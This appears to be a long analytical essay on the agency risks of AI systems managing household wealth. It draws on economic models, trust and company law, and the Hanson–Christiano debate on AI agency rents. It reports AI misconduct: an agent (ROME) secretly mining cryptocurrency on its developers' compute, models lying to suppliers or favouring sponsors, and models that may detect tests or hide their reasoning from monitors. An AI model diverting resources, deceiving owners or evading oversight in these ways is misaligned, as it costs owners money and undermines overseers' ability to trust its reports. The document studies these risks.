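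Customers lose even when the company pays everything back. Suppose the company borrows $100,000 of the household's money without asking, with a 90% chance of returning it all and a 10% chance of losing it all. The household bears an expected loss of $10,000 and receives no interest for the risk. Nine times out of ten, the money is returned and the household's statement shows nothing wrong.

The response to regulation is somewhat encouraging because it suggests that rules can change what a model does. But a model that follows a rule because it expects a penalty may ignore the rule when no penalty is likely. The study's models were also playing a role in a written scenario, so they did not hold the deposits or have to keep a scheme going for months.

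### Agents that cost their owners

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on the model ROME by a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an agent that diverted its owners' property. During training, the agent used some of its developers' computing power to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been instructed to do this, and its tasks did not require it. The developers were the owners here because they paid for the computing power.

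The team discovered the mining because a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers. They first treated it as an ordinary security breach, then found that the times of the alerts matched records of the agent's activity. No one had told the agent to mine anything, and the team regarded the behaviour as a side effect of training by trial and error.

ROME shows that an agent can divert its owner's resources without being told to. It is much weaker evidence that the agent wanted money, because an agent that tries many actions during training may stumble on cryptocurrency mining without having any lasting aim for the proceeds. Discovering the mining also depended on a security system flagging the agent's network traffic as suspicious. An AI manager that bought slightly too much computing from an approved supplier would not set off such an alarm, and the records would show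 an ordinary purchase.

There is more evidence that AI advisers will favour a company that pays. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied models whose instructions gave them a commercial reason to act against the user, and most did so in at least some situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as an alternative. Some models hid prices when a comparison would have hurt the sponsor.

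The company deploying these models had described its interests in their instructions, and the models put those interests ahead of the user's rather than pursuing money for themselves. A regulator could demand to see such instructions, unlike a preference that a developer had trained into the model.

Models can also favour their own developer without being told to. *DarkBench* (2025), by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, used 660 prompts to test language models for six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including bias towards the developer's own products, which some of the models showed. A chatbot that ranks its developer's chatbot above others is a mild case, and it may simply have learned that ranking from its training data. But the household's manager will regularly choose between its developer's services and competitors' services.

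Users may not notice advertising in a chatbot's answers. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues gave 179 people chatbots with or without targeted advertisements in their answers. Participants had difficulty spotting the advertisements and preferred answers with unlabelled ones. Once told about the advertisements, they considered them manipulative.

None of these experiments followed an AI manager that ran an owner's portfolio for a year while its developer stood to gain from bad trades. There is little evidence of self-dealing against owners. Apart from ROME, it consists mostly of recommendations in short conversations, and the strongest results come from models instructed to favour a sponsor.

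Part of the reason is that the well-known tests could hardly have detected it. A model that runs a vending machine alone in Vending-Bench 2 has nowhere obvious to divert profits from Vendings and Stuff, because it has no account of its own and the test includes no business owned by its developer. Andon Labs could make the test more informative by adding a wholesaler that is owned by the model's developer and charges 2% more than its competitors, then counting how often the model chose it. Swapping the owners' names, as in the bond-quote test suggested earlier, would show whether the name made the difference.

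### Judging managers that do not exist yet

The Vending-Bench record for a model running a vending machine alone rose from $5,478 at the start of February 2026 to $15,515 by September, but the models' conduct showed no clear trend. Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and Fable 5 behaved worse, while GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. A household could not have predicted from one version's conduct how the next would treat suppliers, let alone how it would treat an owner.

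Later tests may also be harder to interpret. Andon Labs relies partly on a model's written reasoning to decide whether a false statement was a lie. The UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. If that continues, testers might count fewer lies even if models lie just as often. A very capable AI manager might also recognise a test and behave well until it ended, so owners would see its best results while deciding how much to entrust to it.

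METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, considered the larger question of catastrophic harm in an October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of such harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

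The tests with real money fit METR's explanation. An agent that cannot make a small online shop profitable is unlikely to hide a scheme from competent investigators for years. But owners will lose this protection as agents improve, and people will hand over their whole wealth only to agents far more capable than today's. If today's risk were low mainly because of alignment training, owners would have more reason to expect it to stay low.

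METR's judgement also concerns catastrophes, which require far more ability than a 1% leak. Opus 5.5 could already invent a supplier's price and use it to get its owner a better deal. It would be easier for it to accept a worse deal from its developer's broker and report only the price it paid.

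## How large the loss can become

A household that suspects its manager of taking $10,000 a year could try paying it to stay honest. In a simple economic model, the cost of doing this depends mainly on how well the household can tell a faithful manager from an unfaithful one.

### The price of a faithful manager

Let B be the amount that the manager's side could divert each year. The household cannot observe any diversion, but it gets a rough signal of the manager's conduct, such as an auditor's verdict. The verdict is good with probability p if the manager is faithful and with a lower probability q if it is not. The household pays a bonus, w, after a good verdict and nothing after a bad one, and it cannot fine the manager.

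A faithful manager can expect pw on average. An unfaithful one can expect only qw in bonuses, but it also keeps B. The manager therefore has a reason to stay faithful only if pw is at least qw + B, which means

w ≥ B / (p − q)

Suppose B is $10,000 and p is 0.9. If an unfaithful manager gets a good verdict 40% of the time, the bonus must be at least $20,000. If it is better at looking honest and gets one 80% of the time, the bonus must be at least $100,000. A faithful manager earns the bonus nine years in ten, so the household pays an average of $18,000 a year in the first case and $90,000 in the second. If the manager would otherwise have worked for its running costs, which the household covers separately, the whole payment is agency rent, even though the manager diverts nothing.

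Sometimes the household would do better to tolerate the diversion. If it loses only the $10,000 that the manager's side gains, even $18,000 is too much to pay for honesty. But diversion often costs the household more than the manager's side gains. To earn $10,000 in commissions for the developer's broker, the manager might trade so often that taxes and poor prices cost the household $30,000 in all. It would then be worth paying $18,000 for honesty, but not $90,000. The price of honesty equals the $30,000 loss when q is 0.6, and at higher values of q a well-informed household would knowingly let its manager cheat.

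A household that misjudges q does even worse. Suppose it believes q is 0.4 and offers a $20,000 bonus, but q is really 0.8. If the manager diverts the money, it gives up only $2,000 in expected bonuses and gains $10,000. The household then pays an average of $16,000 a year in bonuses and also loses the $30,000.

Fines could remove the rent. With q at 0.4, a $20,000 fine after every bad verdict would keep the manager faithful without any bonus. The household would only have to add $2,000 a year to make up for the fines that a faithful manager sometimes pays by bad luck. An AI system usually owns nothing the household could take, though its developer does. But fines do not remove the rent in every version of the problem. In the model in *Providing Certainty* (2026), an agent chooses when to invest and can earn a rent even if nothing limits how much it can lose. The principal cannot simply lower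 the agent's reward in every situation, because that can also weaken the agent's reason to act when the principal wants.

### Competition between managers

If many managers want the job, each might offer to work for a smaller bonus until no rent remains. Wei Dai raised this objection to *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020). Carlier and Davidson had written that agents inevitably get some rents. They weakened this to say that AI agents could get some, and added that only something close to perfect competition would remove rents altogether.

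In the model above, the household should refuse the cheapest offer. If it takes a $20,000 bonus to keep a manager faithful, a manager that accepts $5,000 will collect the bonus and also divert the $10,000. Competition can still help the household find a manager with less to gain from cheating (a smaller B). But copies of one AI system sold by one developer all have the same B, so choosing among them doesn't help.

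*Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents* (Biais and Landier, 2018) shows that managers can earn rents even when they are plentiful and investors set the terms. In the model, a manager who works earns a return of R for the investor. A manager who shirks gets a private benefit, and the investment may return nothing. The private benefit grows with the complexity of the task, b, which runs from 0 to 1. To make the manager work, the investor must pay at least b × R. If R is $50,000 and b is 0.2, the manager gets $10,000, even though another manager could do the same job.

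Managers in the model also choose how complex their skills will be, and each generation chooses more complex ones than the last. An investor could hire an older manager with simpler skills, but older managers are harder to motivate because they will retire too soon for promised future pay to influence them. Investors must also pay a small cost to search for someone else. Biais and Landier note that without this cost, complexity would not rise beyond what suits investors. They also find that pay in American companies between 2010 and 2016 grew more in industries where complexity grew more, but do not claim that complexity caused the difference.

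An AI manager doesn't have to retire, so a household could delay its pay for decades, which would lower the rent for a given task. But the developer could respond by moving the household's money from index funds into private contracts that few people understand. The household can limit this by comparing its results, after all payments, with what it could earn from an index fund on its own. But if AI-managed assets earned far more than index funds, the rent could still be very large.

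### What the manager would have to want

This analysis assumes that the manager compares a bonus with what it could divert and chooses the larger. Whether AI systems behave this way is disputed. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) treats the AI as carrying out instructions, with "no separate utility, participation decision or strategic choice of effort". On that view, the AI needs no bonus, and the household should worry about the human wealth manager who instructs it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise argues that incentive pay "has no purchase" on an artificial agent, which leaves monitoring and built-in limits as the remedies.

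Rauba and colleagues argue the opposite, that AI agents may fit economists' assumptions better than people do because developers explicitly train them to maximise an objective. But an agent that maximises an objective does not necessarily care about money. Carlier and Davidson expect AI systems to work without wages, and suggest that computing capacity could replace pay in the model, since an AI needs it to run.

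The model fits the developer much better. A developer wants revenue, would lose a bonus or a customer after a bad verdict, and can train the AI to behave differently. The household could make its payments to the developer depend on the auditor's verdict even if the AI wanted nothing. In the case of drift, the manager neglects resilience because of how its developer trained it, not because it weighs B against w, so a bonus would change its conduct only if the bonus led the developer to retrain it.

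### Whether cleverer managers take more

The formula has no term for the manager's intelligence. Robin Hanson considers this important in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Economists typically assume that agents are perfectly rational, in effect infinitely smart, and still find modest rents. They have found that agency problems are worse when more is hidden, results are noisier, agents are more unusual, or agents can coordinate more easily, but not when agents are smarter. Hanson therefore expects agency losses to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI managers produce twice as much, they might take about twice as much, and the owner would still gain.

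Hanson imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a fortune. He suspects that the child does better on average by choosing more capable managers. For example, a capable manager who earns 9% and diverts 2% would leave the child with 7%, more than an honest but less capable manager who earns 5%.

However, a perfectly rational agent in these models usually chooses from a short list, such as working or shirking. A more intelligent real manager might add to that list by finding new ways to divert money, which would raise B. It might also become better at passing audits, which would raise q. In the example above, raising q from 0.4 to 0.8 made honesty five times as expensive, although the manager was equally rational in both cases. Owners might reduce B and q by using equally capable AI systems to audit their managers.

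Losses can also be large in some models. *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem* studies agents whom the principal cannot fine. It compares the total value created when the agent makes the effort that is best overall with the value created under the contract the two parties actually reach. In the worst case, the ratio of the first to the second equals the number of effort levels the agent can choose from. With ten levels, nine-tenths of the possible value could be lost. This is an upper limit, not a forecast, and it counts value to both parties.

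Carlier and Davidson think Hanson misread Christiano's scenario, although they concede that its wording invited that reading. They asked Christiano whether the scenario required unusually high agency rents. He replied that the problem was "just that agency rents make AI systems collectively better off". He thinks people would probably still be richer than before in absolute terms, as Americans are when China grows richer. They would be worse off only relative to AI, unless a later conflict also made them poorer in absolute terms.

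Ordinary agency rents are enough for Christiano's scenario if they accumulate. Economists who study agency measure what an agent earns, but not what it does with the money. As Carlier and Davidson put it, if an employee buys a gun with their wages and later shoots the employer, that is very bad for the employer, but it is not an agency rent. Modest rents in economists' models are therefore not evidence for or against such a conflict.

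Carlier and Davidson also doubt that the models fit an owner who understands far less than the manager. They searched extensively and asked several specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Hanson has replied elsewhere that such models exist and do not show large extra rents. When a reader asked for examples, Hanson linked to papers, but the reader found that in each one either the principal was fully rational or both parties were equally limited.

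Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, said it was easy to write a model in which the principal unknowingly rewards a disastrous action. Economists see little point in publishing such a model because its conclusion follows so directly from its assumption. In *All of RobinHanson's Comments + Replies*, Hanson answers that real principals are often unaware of things, so economists would have had every reason to model unawareness if it caused a large share of agency problems. He adds that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even though their conclusions follow directly from their assumptions.

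Hanson also thinks the complaint that economists' results depend on their assumptions could apply to any theory. He says he never claimed the literature was strong evidence against high rents, only that those who expect AI to be radically different should have to argue for it. That is fair, and the evidence that owners cannot judge results, transactions or reports is such an argument. But it supports the claim that losses could continue for a long time more strongly than the claim that they could be enormous.

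### Institutions that punish betrayal

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objects that the literature Hanson relies on takes courts and police for granted. Managers in economists' models may shirk, but they do not abolish the contract. Armstrong responds to Hanson's example of a child monarch with real cases. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi, as regent, put China's Guangxu Emperor under house arrest. Athitayawong, a ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days.

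Critics replied that Armstrong had chosen these cases from a list of child rulers who lost their thrones. The relevant comparison is how often children and adults were deposed. Armstrong pointed out that advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too, but that makes the gap in ability between ruler and adviser look less important. If advisers depose adults as often as children, the danger lies in delegating power at all, even to an adviser no cleverer than the ruler.

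The cases also involve open seizure, since everyone knew that Edward V had lost the throne. For a household whose manager keeps every institution intact and takes 1% a year, a better comparison would be how much guardians quietly took from rich orphans.

Carlier and Davidson add that people would soon notice if they could not enforce contracts with AI systems, and would stop using them. A commenter on their essay reasonably objected that people might notice and carry on, because the losses might be small compared with the benefits. The household that earns 7% after losing 2%, for example, would be right to keep its manager if the only alternative earned 5%.

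### When every manager diverts a little more

Hanson expects losses to grow in proportion to activity, but this also leaves out how managers might affect one another. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that each give an AI agent some computing capacity. The agent values both the firm's profit and a score it can raise through unauthorised work, such as passing tests without doing the intended job. It diverts capacity to this work until one more unit would add no more to the score than to expected profit.

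Falling wages limit diversion to some extent. When agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for people to work with, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful computing more profitable, which gives each agent a reason to divert less. But Pinter also assumes that diversion raises the risk of a disaster that would destroy part of every firm's output and leave the agents' scores untouched. As that risk grows, useful work is worth less to the agent and diversion becomes more attractive.

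The same economy can end up with either little diversion and high profits or a lot of diversion and low profits, depending on the risk that agents expect. Losses that are small while few managers divert money might therefore grow abruptly and disproportionately.

To estimate the loss roughly, Pinter asked leading AI systems to suggest realistic values for the model's parameters. Their central values produced a single outcome with fairly little diversion, but their pessimistic ones could produce much greater losses. This is weak evidence because the values are guesses by the same kind of system the model describes. Wages would restrain diversion less if AI did almost all the work, though in a version of the model with two industries, the prices of goods can also restrain it.

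### What a small leak costs over decades

Suppose the household's $1 million grows at 7% a year and the household spends none of it. After 40 years it has $15.0 million. If a manager diverts 1% of the assets each year, growth falls to 6% and the household ends up with $10.3 million. It has lost $4.7 million, or nearly a third of what it would have had.

Of the household's $4.7 million loss, the manager took about $1.5 million over the years, and the other $3.1 million or so is growth the household would have earned on that money. The early losses are the most expensive. The $10,000 taken in the first year would have grown to about $140,000 by the end, a loss that is hard to see in a quarterly report.

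Finding the leak sooner limits the damage. As calculated earlier, the household would need 16 years to prove the leak if its account followed its benchmark fairly closely. If it then switched to a loyal manager, it would end up about 14% poorer than if it had never had a leak, instead of 31% poorer.

In a faster economy, the loss depends heavily on whether the manager takes a share of the assets or a share of the return. At 30% growth, $1 million becomes $2.6 billion in 30 years. A manager that took 1% of the assets each year would reduce that by about a fifth. One that took a tenth of each year's return would cut growth to 27% and halve the result, to $1.3 billion. At 7% growth, taking a tenth of the return would reduce the result by only 18% over the same period. If managers' takings rise in proportion to what they produce, as Hanson expects, then each decade of disloyalty costs the owner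 more when growth is faster, although the owner still ends up richer.

Small losses matter more to owners who live on their capital. Suppose a household earns 5% a year on $1 million and spends the whole $50,000, so its capital never shrinks. If the manager diverts enough to reduce the return to 4% and the household keeps spending $50,000 a year, it will have about $880,000 after ten years and nothing after 41. A household that noticed the falling balance could spend less, but it might blame the markets rather than the manager.

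### Millidge's shrinking share

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, applies similar arithmetic to humanity as a whole, questioning the common expectation that humans will stay in charge of an AI economy because they own the capital. He compares humans to the landowning aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who began with most of the capital and control of politics but lost their dominance within one or two centuries. New wealth came from factories and railways, and most of it went to newcomers.

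Millidge argues that owners could hold on to everything only if they captured all the value that the new economy created. They would have to know exactly what each AI system's work was worth and charge accordingly, which is hardest when everything is changing. If newcomers take 1% of the owners' remaining share in each round of growth, the owners hold 0.99ⁿ of the capital after n rounds. They have lost half after 69 rounds and nine-tenths after about 230. Millidge thinks the real loss would be far greater than 1% per round, because established owners today probably capture less than half of new value.

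The calculation is correct, but it depends on what the 1% is a share of. If newcomers get 1% of all capital each year, owners lose half their share in 69 years. If newcomers get only 1% of each year's new wealth, and the economy grows at 7%, the same loss takes more than a thousand years. The figure of 69 rounds holds only if newcomers get a share of all capital, or if each round creates so much new capital that the old capital hardly matters. The second case is roughly what happened to land in the Industrial Revolution, and it might happen again.

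The aristocrats could have declined even if their managers had never cheated them. By Millidge's own account, much of the decline came from owning the wrong kind of capital. An AI manager could help a household avoid that mistake by moving its money into new industries early, which might be worth far more than the 1% it diverts.

The outcome also depends on what recipients do with the leak. The table shows what the household's $1 million becomes after 40 years at 7%. The leak is 1% of the assets a year in every row except the first.

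| What happens to the money | Household has | Recipients have | Household's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | $15.0 million | nothing | 100% |
| Recipients spend it all | $10.3 million | nothing | 100% |
| Recipients invest half | $10.3 million | $2.3 million | 81% |
| Recipients invest it all | $10.3 million | $4.7 million | 69% |
| Recipients invest it all, and the household spends 4% of its assets a year | $2.2 million | $2.6 million | 46% |

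The leak in the last row is no larger than in the others, but the household spends money and the recipients do not. An AI system with no living expenses could save everything, so owners who live on their capital could lose their majority much faster than in Millidge's 69 rounds. If the recipients instead spent the money on electricity and computing, they would own nothing at the end, but the household would lose just as much.

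Money that leaves the household may still stay in human hands. If it goes to the developer, it belongs to the developer's shareholders, who may be people. Carlier and Davidson quote Hanson's comparison with slavery, in which slave owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence. Most of the wealth that AI generates could likewise go to its owners. The household would still have been cheated, but humanity's share would not have shrunk. The household might even recover some of the money if it owned shares in the developer. Humanity's share would shrink as Millidge describes only if AI systems could hold property of their own, or if people owned property only in name.

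Owners can grow richer while their share shrinks. In every row of the table, the household ends up with more than twice what it began with. Millidge accepts this and thinks almost everyone might live in great abundance as the human share of the economy approaches zero.

### Wealth and influence

A household can lose influence even as it grows richer. With ten times its original wealth, it can buy far better medicine, but it can't have ten times the say in an election if others have grown rich faster. Christiano says we "care about our fraction of influence over the future" as well as how much we own. Carlier and Davidson asked why anyone should care about the fraction rather than the total, and suggested that one party gains influence only when another loses it. A smaller share of the world's wealth could also leave the household with less land and energy, if the supply of both is fixed and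 AI systems or their developers are bidding for them too.

Diverted money would threaten human control more if the recipients acted together. In another comment, Hanson accepts that AI systems may become powerful but doubts that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. AI systems with different aims might compete with each other, and some would want human allies or customers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, replied that AI systems are as much better than humans at coordinating as humans are than horses. Copies of one manager might coordinate especially easily, since they could share the same aims.

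Owners could also lose influence even if none of their money is diverted. Suppose a million households each put $1 million into shares through copies of the same AI manager, and let it vote at company meetings. One AI system then casts the votes attached to $1 trillion of shares. Every household's balance is still correct. Any household could take back its votes, but it would then have to understand the decisions it was voting on.

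## What trust law and company law do for owners who cannot watch

A three-year-old who inherits $1 million cannot read an account statement, question a trade or dismiss the person who manages the money. English judges dealt with owners like this centuries ago, and their decisions grew into trust law. In a trust, one person (the settlor) transfers assets to another (the trustee), who holds the legal title and must manage them for the benefit of others (the beneficiaries). The beneficiaries are often children, adults who have lost their mental capacity, or unborn grandchildren.

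Unlike a child, a household with an AI manager can complain, hire a lawyer and change managers. But it may be no better than a child at judging whether a private loan was worth its price, so trust law's long record is useful evidence of what rules can do for such an owner. Company law provides further evidence, from owners who can at least sell their shares.

### Forbidding the conflict instead of judging the deal

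In Keech v Sandford, an English case of 1726, a trustee held a lease on the profits of Romford market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. The Lord Chancellor ordered him to hold the new lease for the child and hand over the profits, even though the landlord had been unwilling to let the child have it. He admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he warned that if trustees could profit from a landlord's refusal, few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries.

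American courts call their version of this the "no further inquiry" rule. Langbein (2005) explains in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* that a beneficiary can cancel a deal in which the trustee had a personal interest without showing that the terms were unfair. The beneficiary can do this even if the trustee acted in good faith, paid a fair price or made money for the trust. The beneficiary can also claim the trustee's profit, or compensation for losses that followed. In a New York case over the estate of the painter Mark Rothko, executors with a conflict of interest had to pay for the later rise in value of paintings they had sold.

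Suppose the household's manager buys a private loan from the developer's own fund for $100,000. If the household had to prove the price unfair, it would need an expert valuation and might still lose. Under the strict rule, it would only have to prove that the developer owned the fund, which an owner can find out without being able to judge the price.

The rule is harsher on trustees than it looks, because only the beneficiary can cancel the deal. If the household had bought ten such loans and four had lost value, it could return those four and keep the other six, provided it didn't wait too long. No sensible trustee would sell on those terms, so the rule discourages such deals.

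Courts can also make a trustee surrender a profit when the trust has lost nothing. In Boardman v Phipps, decided by the House of Lords in 1966, a solicitor used what he had learned while acting for a trust to buy shares in a company that the trust partly owned. He improved the company, and both he and the trust made money. Although he had acted honestly, he had to give up his profit, less a payment for his work. This remedy would help a household whose manager passed a bargain to the developer's fund, since the household's own accounts would show no loss. But it is a weak deterrent by itself, because a trustee who gives up the profit only when caught still gains on average.

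### Accounts, custody, bonds and approval

A trustee must keep records and be able to explain everything that came in and went out. If records are missing, courts generally resolve the doubt against the trustee. In most lawsuits the plaintiff has to prove the case, but here the trustee holds nearly all the evidence. Kolt notes that agency law similarly requires the agent to show that it disclosed enough to the principal.

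Trustees must also keep trust assets separate from their own, and regulators often require an outside firm to hold a client's investments. Madoff's clients lacked this safeguard. Separate custody protects the household against seizure of its assets and invented holdings, but not against trades made at a bad price.

Courts often require a guardian or executor to buy a bond, which is a kind of insurance for the beneficiary. If the guardian steals, the insurer repays the beneficiary and then pursues the guardian for the money. Because its own money is at stake, the insurer has a reason to investigate the guardian before anything goes wrong.

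A trustee who wants to make a deal despite a conflict of interest can ask a court to approve it first. The court can appoint someone to represent children or people not yet born. This suits the sale of a family house much better than a manager's 50,000 transactions a year. A court could instead approve a whole class of transactions, such as trades through the developer's broker at no more than a stated commission, but somebody would have to check that the manager kept to the limit.

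### Whose agent the trustee is

Sitkoff (2004), in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law*, uses the economics of agency to explain trust law. In a large company, the main agency cost arises between shareholders and managers. A trust has two main sources of agency cost, because the trustee acts both for the settlor, who set the terms, and for the beneficiaries, who bear the gains and losses. Sitkoff argues that the law should reduce the agency costs of having one person manage property for another's benefit, but only as far as the settlor's original instructions allow. He thinks traditional trust law largely does this.

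A household that hires an AI manager is usually both settlor and beneficiary, though at different times. In an earlier example, the manager wrote letters that persuaded the household to halve its spending from $40,000 a year. If the household had placed its money in a trust with firm instructions to pay out $40,000 a year, the manager would have had less to gain by persuading the household to spend less. The household would lose some flexibility, since instructions its members write at age 40 may not suit them at 80.

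In *The Limitations of an Economic Agency Cost Theory of Trust Law*, Tritt objects that Sitkoff's approach steers trust law towards maximising wealth, when the settlor may have cared about something else, and assumes that the interests of trustees and beneficiaries conflict. A household that would never sell the family farm has reason to share the first worry. But Sitkoff puts the settlor's instructions first, so the household could protect the farm by instructing the trustee to keep it, though wishes it never thought to write down would be harder to protect.

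### Whether to relax the strict rule

Langbein accepts that conflicts of interest are dangerous, but argues that the strict rule also prevents deals that would help beneficiaries. He points out that conflicts are everywhere. A dentist who recommends a $1,000 gold crown profits from supplying it, yet nobody proposes that dentists stop fitting crowns.

Langbein argues that judges settled on the rule about two centuries ago, when the courts that handled trusts were so bad at establishing facts that it made sense not to try. Courts have since become much better at it, and trustees keep better records and must disclose more. The rule has also acquired many exceptions. A settlor can authorise a conflict, beneficiaries can consent to it, and a court can approve it in advance. Statutes let banks that act as trustees deposit trust money with themselves and invest it in their own funds. Langbein would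 let any trustee defend a conflicted deal by proving that it was prudent and in the beneficiary's best interest.

The law professor Melanie Leslie replied in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (2005) that trust beneficiaries lack the protections that make a looser rule tolerable for shareholders, such as a market in which to sell and a share price that falls when managers misbehave. She argued that letting trustees defend self-dealing afterwards would encourage more of it, and that beneficiaries would bear much of the cost of arguing about fairness against someone who controls the evidence. In her view, the existing exceptions are less generous than they look because many require the trustee to disclose the conflict and get permission first.

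The dispute depends on how many bad deals the manager makes and how many of them courts cancel, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that under the looser rule the household's manager makes 100 deals a year with the developer's businesses. Eighty save the household $200 each and 20 cost it $400 each. Even if courts cancel none of the bad deals, the household gains $8,000 a year compared with a ban. But a manager that gets away with bad deals may make more of them. If 60 of the 100 are bad and courts cancel none, the household loses $16,000 a year. To break even, it needs courts to cancel two-thirds of the bad deals, but a household that cannot recognise a bad deal will seldom take one to court.

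Langbein's proposal protects against this by making the trustee prove that the deal was good. If a judge could not tell, the trustee would lose, as under the strict rule. But the proposal would protect the owner less than the strict rule if the judge wrongly believed the trustee, which is a serious risk with an AI manager that can write a convincing justification for almost any price. Kolt mentions a similar idea for AI agents that would have the same weakness, a presumption of disloyalty that the agent could overcome by explaining how its actions helped the user.

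Leslie's argument is stronger for owners who can't judge fairness at all. Much of Langbein's case depends on courts being able to find out what happened and whether it was fair. That is reasonable when the trustee is a bank and the asset is a house, but much less so when the manager understands the asset better than any expert witness. Langbein would decide whether to allow a conflict by weighing its dangers against its benefits, and the dangers are greater here.

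A strict ban could still harm the household. If the developer's own research service were the best available, the household would have to use a worse one or authorise the conflict of interest. Authorisation is also the easiest way around the rule, because the developer would probably write the standard mandate and could include permission to trade with the developer's own businesses in a paragraph that few households would read.

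The law has already relaxed its rules for some agents who resemble AI managers. The legal commentary site JD Supra quotes a model American statute on powers of attorney, which people use to let someone else handle their affairs, sometimes because they are losing the capacity to do so themselves. Under the statute, an agent who acts carefully and in the principal's best interest "is not liable solely because the agent also benefits from the act". A developer of AI managers would much prefer this standard to the stricter one in Keech v Sandford.

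### How companies manage without a ban

Company law once had the same strict rule, according to Langbein, but replaced it with rules for managing conflicts of interest. In most American states, a deal between a company and one of its directors can stand if it was fair, or if informed directors or shareholders with no personal interest in it approve it. An outside auditor checks the accounts. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, and their lawyers often work for a share of the winnings, which gives them a reason to look for misconduct. If insiders waste enough money, the share price falls and someone may buy the company and dismiss them.

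When these devices work, it is because someone other than the ordinary shareholder can judge the company and has a reason to. Professional investors study its accounts, and a bidder for the whole company can profit from discovering that it is badly run. Sitkoff's essay *Trust Law, Corporate Law, and Capital Market Efficiency* contrasts this with trusts, whose governance developed without these capital market checks. The household's account is like a trust in this respect, because it has no independent directors, no share price and no bidder who could profit by replacing its manager.

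The AI manager's developer may have directors and auditors, but they protect its own shareholders, who would gain if the manager diverted households' money to the developer. Directors must try to keep the company within the law. This duty should restrain a deliberate scheme, but it gives them less reason to ask why a new version of the manager brings in slightly more revenue than the last.

Even shareholders with all these protections do not fare very well. Dyck and colleagues estimated that ordinary scrutiny catches only about a third of corporate fraud, and most of the minority shareholders in the European tunnelling cases lost in court.

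### How weak beneficiaries have fared

From 1887, the US government divided much tribal land into individual plots and held many of them in trust for Native Americans. It leased the land for grazing, logging and drilling, and was supposed to pay the income into individual accounts. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet tribe in Montana, sued to make the government account for the money.

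A federal appeals court found in 2001 that the government did not know how many accounts it held. The government's system listed more than 300,000, while the plaintiffs believed there were over 500,000. The government also didn't know the correct balances and lacked the records to work them out. The case, by then called Cobell v. Salazar, went on for 13 years before the two sides agreed in December 2009 to settle for $3.4 billion. About $1.5 billion was for the account holders, and most of the rest was to buy back plots that had been split among many heirs. The first payments went out three years later.

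No one ever produced the full account Cobell asked for. One judge awarded the plaintiffs about $456 million of the roughly $47 billion they sought, but an appeals court threw out the award. The $3.4 billion settlement was a compromise, so it does not measure how much went missing.

The beneficiaries had a legal right to an account and a trustee that could certainly pay, but these were not enough when the records were missing. The government is an unusual trustee, since its beneficiaries could not easily switch to another trustee and Congress controlled the funding for the accounting. An AI manager should also keep far better records. The parallel is closer in the size of the claims, since many accounts were so small that hardly anyone could have afforded to sue alone. A household losing $10,000 a year to an AI manager would face much the same problem.

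A court can appoint a guardian for an adult who can no longer manage their affairs, and can require the guardian to post a bond, file regular accounts and get permission for large transactions. In *Guardianships* (2010), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, identified hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and financial exploitation by guardians in 45 states and the District of Columbia between 1990 and 2010. In 20 cases that it studied closely, guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people.

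Courts had failed to supervise the guardian properly in 12 of those 20 cases, which shows that courts can have the right powers and not use them. The GAO selected the cases, so they can't be used to estimate what proportion of guardians steal, and in 2016 it reported that the national extent of such abuse was unknown. The GAO also tested how states screen guardians by inventing two applicants, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number. In all four states where it tried this, the applicants obtained certification or met the requirements for it. Supervision might improve somewhat if AI systems read the accounts that overworked court staff now file unread, though they would catch a missing $50,000 more easily than a transaction at a poor price.

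Charities have a related weakness. The people they help often have no right to sue, while a household has that right but may never know it should use it. *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations* blames the failure of charity oversight on strict limits on who may sue, combined with very high agency costs. It proposes that charities or their founders hire independent monitors with the power to enforce the rules in court.

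### What the law assumes about the manager

A human trustee who steals may lose a house, a career or several years of freedom. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that American agency law relies on an agent's self-interest to keep it loyal, and that this fails when the agent, like an AI manager, has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. Insurers could still write a bond for an AI manager, but they would have to recover any payout from the developer.

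Punishing an AI agent achieves nothing unless the agent fears punishment, but Kolt describes why training agents to fear it could backfire. An agent that valued its own money might respond to fines, but it would also have a reason to take the household's money. An agent that valued its own freedom might resist being shut down.

Dismissal does not depend on what the AI manager wants, because the household can stop using it, though Kolt notes that this may be costly when a lot depends on the agent. Dismissal helps only if the replacement behaves differently. Someone who dismissed a dishonest accountant wouldn't normally rehire them, but a household could easily replace its AI manager with another company's that runs on the same model.

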